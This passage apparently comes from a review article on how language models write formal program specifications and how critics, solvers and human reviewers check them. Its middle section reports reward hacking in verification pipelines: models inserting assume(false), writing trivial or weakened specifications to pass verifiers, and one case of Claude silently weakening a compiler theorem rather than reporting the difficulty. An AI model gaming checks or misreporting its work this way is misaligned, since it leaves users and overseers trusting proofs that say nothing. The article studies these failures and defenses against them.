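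The alternative is to compare the description directly with the request. This check uses the request itself, but something has to judge whether the two English texts mean the same. GPT-4's postcondition for shared elements might be translated back as "every number in the output occurs in both lists, and no number repeats". This describes the postcondition accurately and closely resembles the request, so a reader has to notice that it omits the requirement that every shared number appear in the output. Dai and colleagues mention a method that scores back-translations by comparing numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. Such a score could easily stay high when a requirement is missing.

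### Model critics

A model critic reads the request and the specification together and judges whether they match. This is the easiest of these checks to apply because it needs no reference formalisation, tests or executable specification. It relies on the critic reading the request as the user meant it and noticing where the specification departs from that reading.

The CLEVER experiments are encouraging evidence that models can find faults that other models miss. Claude's work produced the list of 81 faulty problems. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which had no part in compiling it, identified 77 of them between them and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 sound problems. GPT-5.4 alone found 76, and Kimi alone found 62.

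However, the figure of 77 out of 81 measures agreement with Claude. A fault that all three models overlooked would not be on the list, and the table of correlated errors gives reason to expect such faults. The agents also had more to work with than a critic usually does. Each had a second specification to compare with the reference, and tried to prove the two equivalent or to write a program that provably met the reference. A critic that only reads the specification is less likely to find a discrepancy.

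Nair and colleagues include a simpler critic, LeanScorer, which gives a graded score for how well a specification matches the request. On VERINA, two configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol received almost identical average scores, 0.752 and 0.755, although 95 specifications from one passed all the tests and only 29 from the other did. This mismatch may not reflect a flaw in LeanScorer, because software errors had spoiled 127 of the second configuration's 189 test results. Without a trustworthy standard, it is hard to tell whether a critic's score is informative, and Nair and colleagues treat LeanScorer as an auxiliary measure.

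A model critic's objections are more useful than its approval because approval gives readers nothing comparable to check. For example, if the critic objects that GPT-4's postcondition allows the empty list when both inputs contain 4 and 5, anyone can confirm this in a minute, and Dafny can do so faster.

Models can be very good at producing objections of this kind. In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which violate the implicit rules for how software should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The simplest of the four methods worked best.

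In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that the two best methods for finding bugs were code review by an agent and informal correctness proofs. In the second, the model tries to argue that a program is correct, and each place where the argument fails points to a bug. Claude found a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, even though the program uses only the part of Rust that is supposed to be safe. The flaw had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Faisal also reports over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

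A critic could also use informal proof to check a specification, by trying to derive each part of the request from the specification's clauses. With GPT-4's postcondition, it could derive that the output contains only shared numbers, but not that it contains all of them. This is more demanding than asking whether the request and the specification look alike, and it directs attention to what the specification leaves out.

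A model critic's verdict on a specification depends on how the critic reads the request. Nobody disputes the public standard for the Rust compiler that safe code must never read freed memory, and a five-line program is enough to show a violation. A request such as "remove duplicates" has no such standard, so a critic that shares the author's misreading will find no gap in the argument for the specification.

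Combining checkers that work differently can reduce shared errors. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli generates large numbers of test programs, while BigSleep uses a language model. Over six months, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 45, with an overlap of 25%. That comparison tends to understate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60%. On either figure, many bugs were within reach of only one tool, and Groß recommends using both.

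The lesson probably applies to specifications too. A test suite from a programming contest, an equivalence proof and a critic from another developer are likely to miss different things, so they should catch more than three critics from one model family. But if all three checks rely on the same misleading sentence to decide what behaviour is correct, they can all make the same mistake. The six models that misread Councilman and colleagues' request to copy a file would probably all have approved the result if used as critics.

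### Disagreements as questions for the user

When two formalisations differ, a solver can often find an input on which they give different answers. That input gives the user a concrete case to judge, even if the checker cannot determine which answer is right.

The task about rotated words shows how using two languages can expose such a question. In ordinary logic, 13 of Qwen3.6-Flash's 22 valid drafts required True when the second word was empty, and only two were in the group requiring False. A vote would have chosen True without revealing the ambiguity. When the model wrote in the two constructed languages, eight of ten specifications in one required False, and all ten in the other required True. The specifications mostly agreed within each language, and the conflict between the languages exposed the ambiguity. Dai and colleagues found this example by hand, so it shows only that the method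 can reveal ambiguity, not that it usually will.

Sosso and colleagues counted 142 differences between defensible readings in the CLEVER comparisons. Of these, 73 concerned the edges of the allowed input, such as negative numbers and empty lists, and another 37 concerned conditions on the output, such as whether its order matters. One problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without specifying whether a single-digit month is acceptable. A user could easily answer questions like these, but it is easy to forget to ask them.

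Models sometimes mistake a choice between defensible readings of a problem for a bug. Five of GPT-5.4's eight false alarms were on problems where Claude had judged both readings defensible. An agent that makes this mistake may change the specification without asking anyone.

A checker also cannot rely on a model to list every reading the user might have in mind. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write "all and only" the admissible readings of each problem it had not yet matched, with up to four specifications per problem. On 13 problems with sound references, none of the specifications Claude wrote in any round matched the reference. If a user had intended the reference reading, a question offering only Claude's readings would have omitted the right answer.

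## What happens when models are rewarded for passing the check

Claude's failure to list every admissible reading of the CLEVER problems was an honest error, since it gained nothing by leaving one out. Sosso and colleagues also found that when Claude's specifications had the wrong meaning, they more often omitted a requirement than misstated one.

Besides honest errors, weak specifications have two other sources. The pipeline, the series of steps that turns a request into a verified program, may not require a strong specification, or it may keep whatever verifies, which favors the specifications that are easiest to satisfy. All three sources can produce the same postcondition, but they need different remedies. More information about the request reduces honest errors, a better prompt helps when the pipeline requires too little, and selection for easy specifications continues until someone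 changes what counts as success.

### Programs verified without a postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, and did the same for two harder benchmarks. They then looked at what the verifier had proved about the programs it accepted.

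| Benchmark | Programs Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a definition from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 11% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved such things as termination, but nothing about whether the answers were right. Most of the programs did work, but the evidence for that came from tests, not from the proofs. Of all the samples, 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests and 77.4% passed a larger set.

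The prompt is a likely cause. Its worked example is a method with no postcondition, followed by `expect` statements that give sample results. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied the form of the example. Vempaty and colleagues criticise the use of acceptance rate to summarise such a pipeline, but they don't consider the original pipeline defective, since it never asked for postconditions. They say that they did not separate the prompt's effect from other possible causes.

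The 1.9% figure comes from a quick automatic test that the paper calls a gate. A program passes if at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. This is a test of form, as a program that should return the largest number in a non-empty list shows:

| Postcondition | Gate | Captures the request? |
|---|---|---|
| None | rejects | no |
| The result is in the list and no number in the list is larger, written out in full | rejects | yes |
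| `MaxCorrect(nums, result)`, defined as `result >= 0` | accepts | no |
| `MaxCorrect(nums, result)`, defined as the full condition | accepts | yes |

With the third postcondition, a program that always returns 0 verifies and passes the gate, although the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. The second postcondition is a good specification but fails the gate. A missing reference therefore doesn't prove that a specification is empty, and some of the 3.4% of HumanEval programs that had a postcondition but failed the gate may have good specifications. This problem doesn't affect the 94.7% figure.

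Vempaty and colleagues also built their own pipeline, VCG, which writes Dafny, translates it into Rust and requires every verified component to pass the gate. They ran its fully verified programs on tests the pipeline had not seen, and 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on another. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but a failure could also come from the translation, the test software or a mistaken test, and the paper does not distinguish these causes.

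Hidden tests can also miss weak specifications, because a program may be right even though its specification allows wrong answers. On the second benchmark, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed checks that included testing the precondition for equivalence and running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

### Retrying until something passes

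VCG applies its gate inside a loop that sends failed attempts back for repair. Retrying is harmless for proofs, since a valid proof found on the fiftieth attempt is as good as one found on the first. Retrying is riskier for specifications because the checks on them are sometimes wrong.

Suppose a check accepts 95% of faithful specifications and 5% of bad ones. How far we can trust its verdict depends on how often the model writes a faithful specification in the first place:

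| Faithful attempts | Faithful and accepted, per 10,000 attempts | Bad but accepted, per 10,000 attempts | Faithful among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| One in a hundred | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The check is equally accurate in both rows. A pass multiplies the odds that a specification is faithful by 95/5 = 19, which turns 1:1 into 19:1 but 1:99 into only 19:99.

If the model had only one attempt at the harder kind of request, the check would reject its specification about 94% of the time. The user would get no specification, which is a useful warning. A model that retries until something passes needs about 17 attempts on average, and the user then sees the same verdict as for an easy request. If requests are split evenly between the two kinds, 87% of accepted specifications are faithful with one attempt per request, but only 56% are with unlimited retries.

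This calculation assumes that the check favours faithful specifications. A verifier used as the check may instead favour weak ones, because they are easier to prove. Suppose half of the specifications a model writes are faithful and half are trivial, and the model can complete the proof for one in ten of the faithful ones and all of the trivial ones. Then about 9% of the verified specifications are faithful.

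Error messages can also lead a model to weaken a specification. If a model omits the extra loop invariant needed for the "if and only if" postcondition for shared elements, Dafny reports that it cannot prove the postcondition. The model can add the invariant, or it can change `<==>` to `==>` so that Dafny proves a weaker specification. According to *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), generating or revising code and specifications separately often produces either an unfinished proof or a specification "progressively weakened" until it no longer captures the intended behaviour. The paper's repair loop ends with a check that the specification matches the requirement and is not empty.

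### Training on the verifier's verdict

Retrying selects from the specifications a model already tends to write, but training can change what it tends to write. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts, a weak specification that verifies scores higher than a faithful one whose proof is unfinished.

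In an early example, a trick for passing the check spread through prompts, without any change to the model. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus and put the successful translations into later prompts as examples. In a trial on 100 programs, the researchers removed the filters that normally screened these translations. The model wrote one program containing `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept anything that follows. That program became an example, and the trick soon spread to all the other programs. When the researchers blocked it, the model found other shortcuts, including trivial specifications.

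The full system had three filters. The first searched for known tricks such as `assume(false)`, and the second used a model to check whether the translation matched the original program. The third had a model try to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and discarded the specification if the model succeeded. This kind of filter would probably have caught GPT-4's shared-elements postcondition. Weak specifications remained a problem in later synthetic data. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in its Dafny2Verus dataset had preconditions and postconditions that were true of any program, and that 67 tasks were kept after a majority vote over five model judgments of each task.

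In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs, rewarding code that compiled and verified. The share of code that verified rose, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference kept falling, because the models had learned to leave out clauses they could not prove.

The remedy was an extra reward for matching or exceeding the reference. To earn it, a specification's precondition had to accept every input the reference accepted, and its postcondition had to imply the reference's postcondition on those inputs. This stopped the decline but slightly reduced the share that verified. A model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had largely written the references, so the quality of that model's specifications limited the quality of the reward.

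*SpecRL* shows what can go wrong when the reference specification is weak. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference required only that a matching item be in the list if the program returned true, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it. It rejected two of the eight wrong answers used as tests. A model rewarded for exceeding the reference added a requirement to return true if the first item matched, which raised the number to five. That already earned the full reward, so covering the rest of the list would not have increased it. The *SpecRL* model, whose reward grew with each wrong answer rejected, required the program to return true if and only if the list contained a match, and this rejected all eight.

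The way *SpecRL* divides its reward also makes the temptation of a trivial specification easy to calculate. A specification earns 0.2 for being readable and compiling, another 0.3 if the program verifies, and up to 0.5 more for rejecting wrong outputs. Without further rules, `ensures true` would reliably earn 0.5. If the model can complete the proof for a faithful specification with probability *p*, and that specification then rejects every wrong output, its expected reward is:

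0.2 + 0.8*p*

This exceeds 0.5 only if *p* is above 37.5%. Before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced a verified program in under 2% of attempts, so it would have earned more reward by writing trivial specifications. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for trivial specifications such as `ensures true`. A clause that requires only slightly more than that may still earn a reward.

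Training on verification does not always make specifications weaker. *SpecRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, and the share of wrong outputs its specifications rejected still rose from 17.8% to 19.1%. Training with the full reward raised it to 22.2%. Removing the reward for verification instead raised it to 29.4%, but the model wrote specifications it could not prove, and fewer programs verified than before training.

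All these wrong outputs come from running an existing program and changing its results. If the program has a bug, a specification that forbids the buggy behaviour will fail verification and lose reward, while one that describes the bug accurately can earn the full reward.

Work on mathematics has found a similar effect. *FormaRL* (2025) trains models to translate mathematical statements into formal ones, and rewards a translation only if it compiles and another model judges that it matches the original. Without the second condition, the trained model's outputs all compiled and none matched. In the paper's example, the whole formal statement is `False`, which cannot be proved but could still earn the reward because no proof was required.

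### Little evidence of deliberate weakening

These experiments do not show that a model identified the right specification and chose a weaker one to get it accepted. If weak specifications receive more reward, training makes them more common regardless of what the model represents about the request. Most of the models were also small, and in several cases the researchers had removed a safeguard to see what would happen.

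Only one case comes close to deliberate weakening. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Code to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The work took about 96 hours and produced 7,783 lines of proof. Part of the theorem concerned programs that run forever. The usual technique requires the translated program to take at least as many steps as the original, but here it could take two steps where the original took three.

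Claude removed the step requirement from the theorem and filled the gap with a zero instead of reporting the difficulty. The change was discovered only when the top-level theorem needed the missing part. Paraskevopoulou calls this silent weakening the most concerning behaviour of the project. But Claude did not consistently hide the problem, since it also left a clear comment beside a blocked proof explaining why the technique didn't work. We can't tell from this case how often such weakening happens.

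In this project, a later proof exposed the weakened statement by relying on it. No later proof relies on the specification of a whole program, so a weakened specification is more likely to go unnoticed until someone reads it or uses the program.

Other evidence fits honest omission at least as well. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) compared Rust programs that Kimi-K2.7-Code wrote to its own specifications with programs it wrote to reference specifications. The same number verified in both conditions, but the share that verified against a specification covering all the requirements was 34 percentage points lower when the model wrote its own. If Kimi had been dropping requirements to make proofs easier, we might expect more programs to verify against its own specifications. The equal totals are weak evidence against that explanation, because some tasks became easier and others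 became harder.

Sosso and colleagues found that where Claude's specifications differed from CLEVER's references, Claude's were more often the stricter ones. Many of those references were faulty and weak, so this doesn't show that Claude's specifications were strict enough. But it suggests that Claude has no general preference for weak specifications when it writes them from a description and nothing rewards it for weakness. How often current models weaken a specification when they get stuck on a proof is still an open question, and it matters to anyone who leaves an agent to work alone.

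### Keeping the author and the prover apart

A model cannot weaken a specification it cannot edit, whatever its motive. Usually, one person or model writes the specification from the request before any code exists. Someone reviews it, and the system then freezes it along with the definitions it uses. Another model, the prover, writes the code and the proof. If the prover finds the specification impossible to meet, it reports the conflict, and the specification's author or the user decides what to change.

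The last step is necessary because some specifications are wrong. No program can meet the over-strict specification for the last drop in a list, so a prover that could only keep trying would waste its effort. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which the prover can submit evidence of a conflict but cannot edit the frozen file. The software environment blocks the edit, so the protection does not depend on the model following an instruction.

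The grader can also ignore any changes the prover makes to the specification. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, marks the regions an agent may edit and copies only those into a fresh version before grading, so the original specification always applies. It also searches the agent's additions for definitions that could make proofs trivial or make them describe something other than what the program does. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) proves existing code against unchanged human-written contracts and rejects any submission that weakens them. The paper reports false successes during the work and warns that its safeguards stop only the kinds of cheating they were written to detect.

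In training, a penalty can make changing the specification a losing strategy. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, recover the specification from each submission and compare it with the original. They arrange the scores so that no form of cheating pays:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
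| Complete proof, specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

If every unfinished proof scored zero, a model that could not yet finish any would have nothing to learn from. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the share of required facts that a submission proves, and fix the list in advance so that the model cannot shorten it. They also add a second model, trained only to write proofs, which rewrites the proof annotations without changing the code. With this help, the share of unseen DafnyBench tasks for which their largest model wrote verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The specifications were fixed, so the model could not have achieved this by weakening them.

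A model that is given a specification can still take advantage of it if it is weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a training run in which the model received specifications and had to write the code. Its reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The thesis's author, Max Tan, inspected five logged problems and found that some of this success was hollow. The specification for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the right answer, and the model called it. That second program would be correct for a user, but it shows little about the model's ability to write algorithms.

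Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade tasks from a larger collection for faithfulness, difficulty and how much of the solution they gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks and removed 149 of the 443 that came from DafnyBench. Training on the remaining tasks was much harder, and reward on unseen problems peaked at 24.7% before falling to 9.7%. We can't tell from the five inspected problems how much of the original 58.1% came from weak specifications, and the filter also selected for harder tasks.

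Philipp also states explicitly that freezing a specification protects it from changes but does not make it correct. Separating the author and prover roles does not remove shared misreadings either, because a prover that misreads the request in the same way as the author will find no conflict to report.

If training rewards the specification's author whenever the prover succeeds, it favors weak specifications, just as it would if a single model did both jobs. The author's reward has to depend on something else, such as the wrong outputs a specification rejects or the user's verdict on examples. Even without training, a pipeline that freezes a specification, abandons it when the proof fails and generates another will eventually accept one that is easy to prove. A record of the abandoned specifications would at least let a reviewer see how many there were and what they required that the accepted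 one does not.

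## How people confirm a specification and how often they err

A reviewer who sees which specifications a pipeline abandoned still has to decide whether the accepted one is right. That takes both knowledge of what the user wants and the authority to decide what the program must do. A colleague who has watched the user clean survey data for years may know exactly how they treat repeated answers, but cannot decide for them what the program must do. A manager may have the authority to approve a specification and know almost nothing about the work.

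A machine could supply much of the information. A model can learn from past projects, documents and conversations what a user would accept, and it may retain more of them than the user does. It can also point out consequences the user missed. *FCP* (2026), which describes a protocol for checking AI-generated work, gives the example of a store that asks for a checkout function with seven rules. One rule makes shipping free from $50, and another requires that the total never drop when a customer adds something to the order. But $49.99 of goods comes to $54.98 with shipping, while $50 of goods comes to $50, so no program can follow both rules.

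A solver can find this conflict, but it cannot determine which rule the store should give up, because the owner may not have decided. A model might correctly predict that the owner will keep free shipping, but the owner can still overrule that prediction.

The owner could also delegate authority by letting a model decide how to resolve such conflicts, and the model's choice would then count. But the owner decides how far the delegation extends and can withdraw it. Delegation also does not guarantee a good choice. If the model abolishes free shipping and the owner is appalled, the model has acted within its authority, but the program is still not one the owner would approve on reflection.

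### How many questions it takes

When the information exists only in the user's head, a machine has to ask for it. Suppose it has a list of *k* candidate meanings for a request and asks yes-or-no questions. After *q* questions there are at most 2^*q* different sequences of answers. If *k* is larger than that, at least two candidates fit the same answers, and the machine cannot tell which one the user has in mind. In the worst case it therefore needs:

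*q* ≥ log₂ *k*

Identifying the right one of 1,000 candidate specifications takes at least 10 yes-or-no questions in the worst case, since nine answers distinguish only 512 candidates and ten distinguish 1,024. Ten are enough only if each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half. If each question can rule only a single candidate in or out, the worst case is 999 questions.

People also give wrong answers. If each answer is wrong one time in ten, the chance that ten answers are all right is only 35%. Information theory gives the value of an unreliable answer. If answers are wrong with probability *p*, independently of one another, each supplies at most this many bits of information:

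1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This quantity is the channel capacity. For *p* = 0.1 it is about 0.53, so each answer gives roughly half as much information as a reliable one, and identifying one of 1,000 candidates takes about 19 questions.

Near-certainty takes more comparisons. Gu and Xu (2023) calculate in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* how many comparisons are needed to find an item's place in a sorted list when some comparisons give the wrong result. For 1,000 items and a 1% chance of ending in the wrong place, their formula gives an average of about 24, though it is exact only in the limit of very long lists.

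That figure assumes a method that uses all the earlier answers to choose each new question. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer is much less efficient. To be 99% sure that all ten answers are right, a machine would have to ask each question nine times, or 90 questions in all. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a bound for this method in which the number of repeats per question grows with the number of different questions, because every majority has to be right.

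These calculations overestimate how reliable people are, because they assume independent errors. A user who has misunderstood a question will probably give the same wrong answer every time it is asked.

This kind of questioning also cannot reveal that the right meaning is missing from the list. The machine asks only about points on which the remaining candidates disagree, so every answer leaves at least one candidate. For "remove duplicates", the list might contain only "keep one copy of each number" and "drop every number that repeats". A user might instead want to remove a number only where it directly follows itself. When the machine asks whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4], this user says no. The machine then chooses "keep one copy", which returns [1, 2, 3, 4], although the user wanted the input unchanged. If the machine had asked the user to type the right output, the answer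 would have matched neither candidate and shown that the right meaning was missing.

### Asking where candidate programs disagree

TiCoder, the research system behind Lahiri's dialogue about [2, 2], asks questions of this kind. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests for the request.
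2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the programs. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by that of the larger, so an even split scores 1 and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0.
4. The user sees the top test and answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the result is undefined for that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and may ask again.

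A test that splits the programs evenly is not always a useful question. In one task, 8 of 80 programs passed a test on an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so this test ranked highest, at 8/11. But the task didn't define a result for an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which eliminated none of the programs.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the study's table lists six people from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, deciding in each which of five suggested programs, if any, was correct. Four of the five had bugs. Participants did one task with no help. In another they first judged two proposed tests as pass or fail, and in the third they first supplied the right outputs for two tests. In those two tasks, TiCoder then removed the programs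 that conflicted with their answers.

| Help from TiCoder | Correct evaluations | Mental workload (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Pass-or-fail questions | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Questions asking for the output | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced participants' reported workload.

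The effect is large, but the study was small, and each figure comes from one task per participant. The researchers chose tests that would each catch one or two of the buggy programs, so anyone who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to inspect. Participants could not edit the code or rephrase the request, and an interviewer answered their questions about what the task meant. The experiment shows that examples help people pick the right program when they already understand the goal and the system asks about well-chosen tests.

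Accuracy also depended on whether the system showed people an answer or asked them to supply one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the right answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer approved it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if TiCoder had proposed 3. Such a mistake is serious because one wrong answer removes every correct program.

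For larger trials, the researchers replaced the user with a reference program that never answers wrongly. On 427 MBPP problems, programs from one version of GPT-4 were right 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one pass-or-fail question and 84% after five. More questions could not have raised this above 87%, because on the other 13% of problems none of the model's 100 suggestions was correct. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports a larger gain for an older model, OpenAI's Codex, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 70% after one question and to 85% after five.

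### Reading temporal logic

Unlike TiCoder's users, who judge examples, someone who approves a specification for a verifier may have to read formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic, a language for stating how quantities may change over time. The 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, looked at positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

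Participants each judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning they guaranteed a win, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards judging specifications valid. They did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. A reviewer who does this will miss weak specifications, because detecting the weakness requires finding a losing plan.

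People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred specifications in English to formulas and decision trees, yet the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The participants were new to the task and faced little consequence for mistakes, so engineers checking a system they know might do better. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers claiming that such formulas are easy to interpret, but none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

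Short formulas are easier. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They began the project after a speaker made a mistake in a short tutorial on the logic and nobody else in the audience seemed to notice. A first survey of 90 students helped them find good questions, which they then put to three other groups:

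| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Every group read formulas more accurately than it wrote them, which favours having models write the formulas and people check them. But about one reading in seven was wrong, even though the researchers had all seen the logic before and the formulas had only a few symbols.

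Many of the errors came from everyday English. In this logic, "the door stays locked until the code arrives" is false if the code never arrives. About half of the 57 students missed this, as did most of the students who thought aloud. Experts made subtler mistakes. One researcher had to specify that a red light is on in exactly one state, and wrote that at some point it is on and then stays off forever. This also allows the light to flash several times beforehand. The participants worked without tools that could have generated such a case.

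### Reviewing postconditions written by models

Few studies have tested people on specifications that a model wrote. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with a description, a correct program and a postcondition from an OpenAI model, and judged whether the postcondition described the function correctly.

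Participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in every case, including when they were wrong. Neither programming experience nor practice writing assertions predicted accuracy.

The gap was widest for a function that returns the shared elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. Of the participants who saw its correct postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect postcondition compares the output with the shared elements of the first list, including repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it forbids the correct output, [1], because it compares that output with [1, 1].

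People sometimes leaned towards rejection rather than approval. On a task about matching parentheses, 82% rejected the incorrect postcondition but only 18% accepted the correct one, which evidently looked wrong to most people.

In this experiment, an "incorrect" postcondition is over-strict, meaning that it forbids some right output. A "correct" one can still be weak. The postcondition for shared elements requires the output to be sorted, free of repeats and made up only of numbers that appear in both lists, so the empty list always satisfies it, just as it satisfied GPT-4's Dafny version. For anyone relying on a proof, weakness is more worrying than over-strictness.

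There is less evidence on whether people notice when a specification is weak. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For correct postconditions, the ratings rose with the share of buggy programs that the postcondition could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18. Reviewers thus had some sense of which postconditions were stronger, but not enough to reliably catch a missing requirement.

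Participants accepted 74% of correct postconditions and 51% of incorrect ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that a postcondition is correct by 0.74/0.51, or about 1.45. If half of all postconditions are correct, 59% of the approved ones are. Unanimous approval from three reviewers would raise this to 75% if their errors were independent. But nine out of ten people accepted the same faulty postcondition for shared elements, so three reviewers might well all have accepted it.

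Some participants saw a plain-language comment describing the postcondition, but these comments did not help overall, even when they were exact. Comments that left out one of the postcondition's requirements led to less accurate judgements than exact comments did, and made participants more confident than having no comment. A reader who relies on such a comment is approving the English description, while the verifier uses the formula.

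In follow-up sessions, ten people thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. They tended to do well when they could match each clause with a phrase in the description. When they worked through a counterexample, it was usually to confirm a suspicion they already had, which may explain why plausible mistakes survived. In the main experiment, participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect postcondition and 97 when they accepted one.

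A more demanding review procedure may help people catch errors. One of the researchers on Wang and colleagues' project reviewed the 300 problems in their Lean benchmark, comparing each component with the description separately and without consulting a model. An error counted only if the reviewer could give a test case that exposed it and a corrected file that passed the existing tests. By contrast, the people who thought aloud in Kaufman and colleagues' study worked through a counterexample in only 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect. The benchmark review missed one of the 22 errors that the team eventually confirmed, though nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

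### Formulas, examples and plain language

These studies set different tasks, so we cannot rank formulas, examples and plain-language restatements by comparing scores across studies. Comparisons within each study are more informative. Siu and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from using English instead of formulas, and Kaufman and colleagues found none from adding comments. Fakhoury and colleagues found a gain from examples, but their participants were choosing between programs.

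People do at least raise objections when a specification is written in plain language. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people reviewed specifications that models had derived from food-safety regulations and written in Gherkin, a format that describes behaviour in structured everyday language. Of their 105 comments, 64 raised possible problems. Each reviewer raised between 3 and 11, so the number of problems reported may depend heavily on who reviews the specification. The comments alone do not show how many of these problems were real, or how many others the reviewers missed.

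Users who know what they want but cannot read logic can check examples more easily than formulas, because they only have to compare one output with what they want, not work out everything a formula allows. But approved examples don't settle what should happen on other inputs.

A system could use a solver to search for outputs that the specification allows and show them to the user. With GPT-4's postcondition, it might show the empty list, which anyone who wanted the shared numbers would reject. The solver would do the searching that people in these experiments did badly, and the user would only have to say what they want. The system would still have to choose which of the many allowed outputs to show, and it could miss the one that would reveal an error in the specification.

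Siu and colleagues similarly recommend pairing each specification with examples of the behaviour it allows. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, since people who judge a single one tend to approve it. Their experiment did not test either suggestion.

Users have the authority to decide what a program should do, but they can still misread its specification, however a system presents it. If a user decides that a search for the empty word should return True, that settles the question. But a user who misreads `==>` and approves GPT-4's postcondition has not decided that an empty list is an acceptable answer. They would reject that answer on seeing it, so the specification is still weak despite their approval.

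## How much text people must still read in verified projects

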